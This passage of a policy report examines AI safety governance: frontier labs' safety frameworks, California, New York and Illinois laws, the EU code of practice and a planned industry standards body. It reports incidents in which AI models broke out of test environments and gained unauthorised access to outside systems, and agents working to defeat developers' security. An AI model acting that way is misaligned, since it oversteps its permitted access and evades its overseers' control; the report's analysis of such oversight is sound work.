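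Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has suitable safeguards. A group of its own staff reviews the test results and safeguards, and its executives decide. If a model reached Critical before OpenAI had adequate protections, the company would halt development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and added extra monitoring and filters, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice enough to meet that threshold.

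The tests leave a lot to judgement. Nobody can safely check whether a novice could make a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes, such as sets of expert questions or experiments that compare people working with and without the model. The company then decides whether the results reach a threshold it wrote itself.

### From one company's policy to industry practice

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, drawing on work by the evaluation nonprofit now called METR. It modeled the framework's levels on the biosafety levels used for laboratories, and promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

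In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. Outsiders sit only on an advisory board. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by some months and still qualify.

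The Frontier Model Forum identifies best practices, supports research and helps members share information about risks. One of its reports, which it presents as a snapshot of emerging practice, describes how companies test for dangerous capabilities. The Forum says it does not lobby, and neither does INPO, but INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants, while the Forum's published work consists of advice.

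In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies could choose those thresholds, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

### What the companies changed

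The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework dropped mass persuasion from the dangers the company tracks. It also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a High-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its protections stricter than the rival's. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards do little good once another has released the same ability without them. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence OpenAI's safeguards.

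In May 2025, days before releasing a model protected under its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, in version 3 of its policy, it dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped the promise when competitors were close, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

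Other changes strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in 2025, and Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports under version 3. Anthropic had also adopted its third-level safeguards before it was sure that the model needed them. But both companies weakened their most demanding commitments and cited their rivals as the reason. Competition had similarly weakened the electric utilities' voluntary rules in the 1990s.

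### What the three laws require

California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025, and the legislature was open about taking the idea from industry. The findings in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company, and they must follow it and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50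 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes control.

Much of this repeats what the leading companies already did. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved, but they need not involve any. They can put the summary in a system card, the technical document they already published with major models.

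Other duties were new:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Large developers must regularly send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.
- They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks.
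- They may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test and into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that would usually count as an incident only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

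New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies most of this. The frameworks that New York and California require are nearly identical. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California asks only how they "approach" it. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no comparable power to make rules about frameworks.

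Illinois enacted the third law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its main addition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The source for the incident-report deadline is a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

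| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

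In all three states, the attorney general enforces the main duties, and the fines are far smaller than the $1 billion in damage that the laws treat as a catastrophe.

### What the drafts lost

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. After the group reported in June 2025, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rewrote the successor bill to fit the recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

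SB 53, which safety advocacy groups had sponsored, then became even weaker. In July 2025, the draft still let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. By September, the bill had been amended "to address opposition concerns", according to another California Assembly analysis. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

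Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. The final law has a narrower provision, which lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent.

The New York bill was weakened more before it became law. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity". She negotiated a text close to California's, and the final law has lower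 fines than the June version and no ban on unreasonably risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the law dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president later campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, who was running for Congress.

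The industry lobbied for weaker laws and got them, which is some evidence for two parts of the Carpenter-Moss test for capture. The remaining part is harder to establish because there is a respectable public-interest case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that early rules may lock in bad policy while late ones may leave the public exposed, and that SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later laws. Hochul's complaint about vagueness was also reasonable, since a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court will call an unreasonable risk.

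One of those co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 expert group that shaped SB 53, and he now works at Anthropic. An adviser to the same report has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, and how soon people who help design the rules may work for the companies that must follow them, but they don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

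### Did the laws copy the practice or only its form?

The netting statutes protected the substance of the dealers' contract, including the termination right that mattered most to them. The state AI laws give the text of any particular framework much less protection. They require developers to have a framework and list the topics it must cover, but they don't choose a threshold, a test or a safeguard. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

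On best practice, the law requires only that a developer describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't name the Frontier Model Forum or any other body, and it doesn't define consensus. If the Forum's reports became the accepted reference, they could influence every framework without any legislature voting on them. But a company that disliked them could probably comply by explaining why it did something else. This ties the law to private standards much more loosely than in Baltimore County, where the latest edition of a private fire-safety standard automatically becomes law.

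The state laws resemble the netting statutes more closely in how they treat later changes. In 1990 Congress protected "any contractual right" to end a swap, so dealers could extend their protection by editing their standard contract. Under SB 53 a large developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so it can reduce its legal duties by editing that framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law gives no one the power to reject the change.

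This gives careful companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of outside testing before every release, and another promises only to consider outside testing. If neither does any testing, California can fine the first up to $1 million, while the second may not have broken the law. Anthropic has separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause commitment, as a voluntary policy. When it dropped that commitment two months later, it treated the change as a matter of company policy.

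The laws still improve on the Seoul commitments, which any signatory could drop without penalty. A developer that never wanted a framework must now write one, and a company that quietly ignores its own framework risks a fine as well as embarrassment. Staff who report a breach have legal protection.

### Who checks

Outside evaluators have given the frameworks low scores. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best feature of every framework would have reached only 52 per cent. That is a poor sign for laws that rely on industry best practice. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade it awarded. Both organisations chose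 their own criteria and relied mostly on public documents, so their scores measure what companies disclose better than what they do.

Only California's law was in force in 2026. That February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking under its safety framework, and the Midas Project said this required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of OpenAI's own wording, which the company was free to change for future models. Private groups can't take such a dispute to court, because only the attorney general can sue.

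The public also can't see how many incidents companies have reported, since the reports are exempt from disclosure. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, but only from 1 January 2027.

Illinois's audits should help with part of this. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law covers auditors' access and the publication of results. But Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the auditor's job is to verify that a developer complies with its own framework, and even that was contentious among some industry groups. Unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who could compare a factory's smoke with a legal limit, an Illinois auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a very lax framework. The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat and at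 the rating agencies.

### California considers setting the standard itself

In 2026 California began to reconsider leaving the content of safety frameworks to companies. In September Newsom issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security and apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. He had just signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets up certification for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

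The resulting report came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its proposals:

- The state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI developers.
- Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down.
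- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The complaint applies fairly well to SB 53, which Newsom signed, because it makes a developer's legal duty whatever the developer chose to write in its safety framework. The proposals would end that arrangement.

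They are still only proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In December, Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) described the Assure Act, a bill that would put outside auditors inside the main developers. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, not only their release.

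Congress could supersede the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers. In July they and others introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements, which increase with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

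That is close to a national version of the Illinois model. The sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If the final bill overrode state law, it could stop California from replacing the companies' standards with its own. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

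## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has put a public authority in charge of drafting safety rules for advanced AI, while American lawmakers are still arguing over whether to do so. In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models. The companies influenced the text, and campaigners accuse them of weakening it, but they have less control over the underlying legal duties than they do in California.

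### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers models that can perform many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

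The EU AI Act doesn't specify which tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. *Article 56* requires the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that help companies apply the law. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. Other companies have to prove compliance another way.

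The European Commission's text of the final code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) therefore overstates the protection when it describes signatories as enjoying a presumption of conformity, like toymakers that follow the official European standards. Signing can still help a company facing a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount. A company can't reduce its duties under the Act by editing its own safety framework, as it can in California.

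### Who wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. More than a thousand people and organisations asked to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly four hundred organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

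The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Companies could not vote on it, whereas utilities vote on American grid standards.

The main developers could refuse to sign the voluntary code, and they knew it would be almost worthless without them. Early in 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without signatures, so the companies would get enough concessions to sign.

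### What changed between drafts

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It changed noticeably in the last two rounds.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that companies must assess | Optional | Not among the four named risks |
| External evaluation | Easier for companies to exempt themselves | Harder to avoid | Required, with two exceptions |
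| Reporting | Performance indicators | No indicators, but stricter reporting commitments | Reports to the AI Office, with deadlines for incidents |

The clearest evidence of lobbying concerns the list of risks. Google and Microsoft each told EU member states that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording. The third draft made it optional, requiring companies to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

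The drafters gave their own reason, which was that other laws, including the EU's data protection and online platform rules, dealt with such risks better. CDT, a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that those laws don't cover the risks that come from the models themselves. Others besides the companies also preferred a short list, since the drafting had already divided those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers from those who gave equal weight to fundamental rights. The final code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The public record doesn't show whether the list would have been the same without Google and Microsoft.

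However, the text became stricter on external evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the third draft had diluted the first draft's safeguards and seemed to strip back protection for whistleblowers, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to avoid independent assessment. Industry had pushed back on external evaluation, according to a participant quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, so the companies lost this point, at least in part. Under the final code, a developer can skip outside evaluators only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer still chooses the evaluator, as it will in Illinois.

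The second draft's performance indicators would have given the AI Office figures for comparing companies. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them and told participants not to expect them back. The Commission attributed the third draft's changes to feedback on the second but did not say whose, so the removal can't be traced to a particular company.

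The final reporting rules are stricter than California's in some respects. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each advanced model. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach caused by their model within five days, and the theft of a model's weights counts as one even if nobody is hurt. The public sees less than in California, because companies need only publish summaries, and only where publishing them helps reduce the risk.

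Each company still sets its own level of acceptable risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on the companies' existing safety practices and their voluntary promises to governments. Public drafting made those practices more uniform and added a regulator to read the results, but it didn't set an independent standard for how safe a model must be.

The companies gained more on copyright, which matters to them financially. Earlier drafts would have required them to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof, and the third draft called only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. The participant who described the resistance to external evaluation said the resistance on copyright was far stronger.

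### The dispute over access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, accused the Commission of giving technology companies privileged access. The chairs had invited model developers to separate workshops, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. Other participants attended crowded online meetings where they could submit written questions in advance and vote for one another's questions, but could speak only if they had a slot. The organisers promised these participants the minutes of the developers' workshops but did not provide them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

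Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had been able to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own documents. The Commission announced separate workshops for model developers in January 2025 in its notice on the second draft, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists those workshops as one of three ways to give feedback. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies were still getting privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

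Meeting the developers separately was reasonable, since they know how their models are tested and would have to carry out the rules. The case for withholding the minutes was weaker, because sharing them would have let other participants answer the companies' arguments.

The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that one of them, Wavestone, had agreed to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. A slanted summary could have misled the chairs, but the campaigners gave no example of one. Christoph Demmke, an expert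 on conflicts of interest whom they consulted, said such ties don't automatically create a conflict.

The companies thought the process favoured their critics. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Both sides had a point, because the companies were outnumbered in the open meetings but had better access outside them. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", while Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the Act. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

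Two parts of the Carpenter-Moss test for capture are fairly well documented here, since the companies lobbied for particular changes and the drafters made some of them. Harm to the public from those changes is harder to show. Leaving discrimination to other laws may have been sensible, and the final code is still stricter than anything the companies had promised voluntarily. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, thought the developers had obtained important concessions.

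### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, had still not signed when enforcement was about to begin in 2026. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the code consistently.

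The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as adequate. The Commission says it can only accept or reject the text as a whole. This position emerged when a member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires companies to keep information on their models' energy use, while the code exempts them in some circumstances. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to justify its position. She opened the inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). If the Commission is right, it has less power over the code's wording than the SEC has over FINRA's rules, although it can still enforce the Act where the code falls short.

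### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to fix a model or take it off the market, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

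The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this timetable. The amendment postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

The AI Office has few people for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole office at 40. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to appoint outside experts to help test a model.

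The code's first hard case came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The code's five-day reporting deadline is meant to prevent this, but it is unclear whether the deadline covered a model still being tested.

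The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined either company.

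The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover either incident because both happened during testing. Officials could answer that a company that lets a model escape from a test has failed to assess its risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can do little about dangers that arise before a model reaches the market, however carefully the experts drafted the code.

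### Technical standards from CEN and CENELEC

Private committees are also writing technical standards under the Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to cover matters such as risk management and human oversight, mainly for high-risk systems. Once officially listed, these standards will carry the presumption of conformity that the code lacks. The Act lets companies rely on a code for general-purpose models only until official European standards cover the same duties, so standards written by such a committee could eventually replace the experts' text.

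The joint committee on AI dates from June 2021. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 experts contribute to it, across five working groups and the national standards bodies. An earlier study by Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that the results will favour large companies over citizens and small firms. Members generally pay their own way, so a large company can send several people to every meeting while a charity may struggle to send one. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed requiring members of the European Parliament to take part in work on any standard that affects fundamental rights.

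The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. The private committee writing them had started work while the law was still under negotiation, so its subject kept changing until 2024. It also has to reach consensus among national delegations. It can adopt international standards directly, but the standards bodies' guidelines bar those standards from addressing legal compliance, which is the purpose of the ones the Commission requested. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) records that a draft on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025. The missing standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

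Companies and campaigners may also have to pay to read the finished standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in free access to standards with legal effect. The international standards bodies have challenged the Commission's response in court. The Ombudswoman is separately examining how the Commission ensures transparency in the development of AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

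## The labs' planned Standards Authority and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026 the US government considered an AI self-regulator modelled on FINRA. The companies would have written and enforced their own rules under a federal agency's supervision. By late September that plan had stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to set up a similar body with no agency supervising it.

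### How the plan lost its supervisor

Thomas, who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a federally supervised self-regulator for AI in April 2026. In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's white paper adopted the FINRA structure. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how Google's version would work. Developers would submit a new model up to 30 days before release, and testers would check it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing any frontier model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

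Meanwhile, the government was dealing with models one at a time. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. An executive order in June provided for voluntary access to new models before release. Thomas thought neither the developers nor the government was happy with this improvised approach.

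Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the FINRA model in a personal essay on 14 July. He wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and he told Axios that it should be running by the end of the year. Others had already suggested FINRA as a model, but Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) predicted that his support would give the idea much more weight. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing. Bessent's regulator would have reported to the SEC, as FINRA does.

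The proposal got no further in public. In August the administration drew up a framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. By then Anthropic had discussed a joint standards body with OpenAI and Google, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on one, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

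Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Zuckerberg seems to have disliked the private version too, as Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that he advised Trump against it.

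The companies that now plan to write the rules had asked for a federal supervisor and didn't get one. That counts against the simplest charge of capture, that they wanted to escape supervision, although it doesn't prove that their motives were public-spirited. An agency like the SEC could have rejected their rules, but by approving them it would also have made them binding on Meta. Stigler thought that industries seek out the state because only the state can force a rule on a competitor who objects. Without federal backing, the three companies can write whatever rules they like, but nobody else has to follow them.

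### The Standards Authority in December 2026

Most public information about the plan comes from one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* of 24 September, and from reports that summarise it. The companies hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

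李 lists four main jobs for it:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors and audit firms

Qualifying auditors could be the Standards Authority's most important job. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. If the authority's certificate became the normal proof of competence, the audited companies would have decided who is fit to audit them, without any legislature voting on it. California has begun certifying verification organisations itself, which would limit the companies' influence over auditor selection there. The authority's written standards might also count as the "industry-consensus best practices" mentioned in California's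 SB 53, though the law only requires developers to explain how they approach those practices.

The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they want to add tests of their own. Nobody has decided how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

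It is also unclear who would belong. The authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not be in the first round, but the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

The group had discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and the investor David Friedberg. Some of them had not heard from the group, and some may no longer be under consideration. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about the chief executive's job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a senior AI adviser at the White House until June 2026. Before that he was a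 partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund the campaign against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

Two possible scientific advisers have closer ties to the companies. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, the evaluation nonprofit whose work Anthropic drew on for its first safety framework. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Christiano would probably fail FINRA's independence test for public governors, but that test applies only to board members, and he would be an adviser. Few people know enough about frontier models to do the job, and most of them have worked with at least one of the companies.

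The companies have not announced a board, funding or any penalty for breaking the rules. If the authority launches without these, it will have less power than NERC had before 2005, because the electric utilities at least all belonged to the same organisation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. 李 describes the Standards Authority as having more power to act than the Forum, and says it might take part in tests directly. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the Authority would help, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation. That suspicion is reasonable as long as the Authority has no penalties to impose, though a working system for certifying auditors would be more than the Forum has produced.

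### The White House accord

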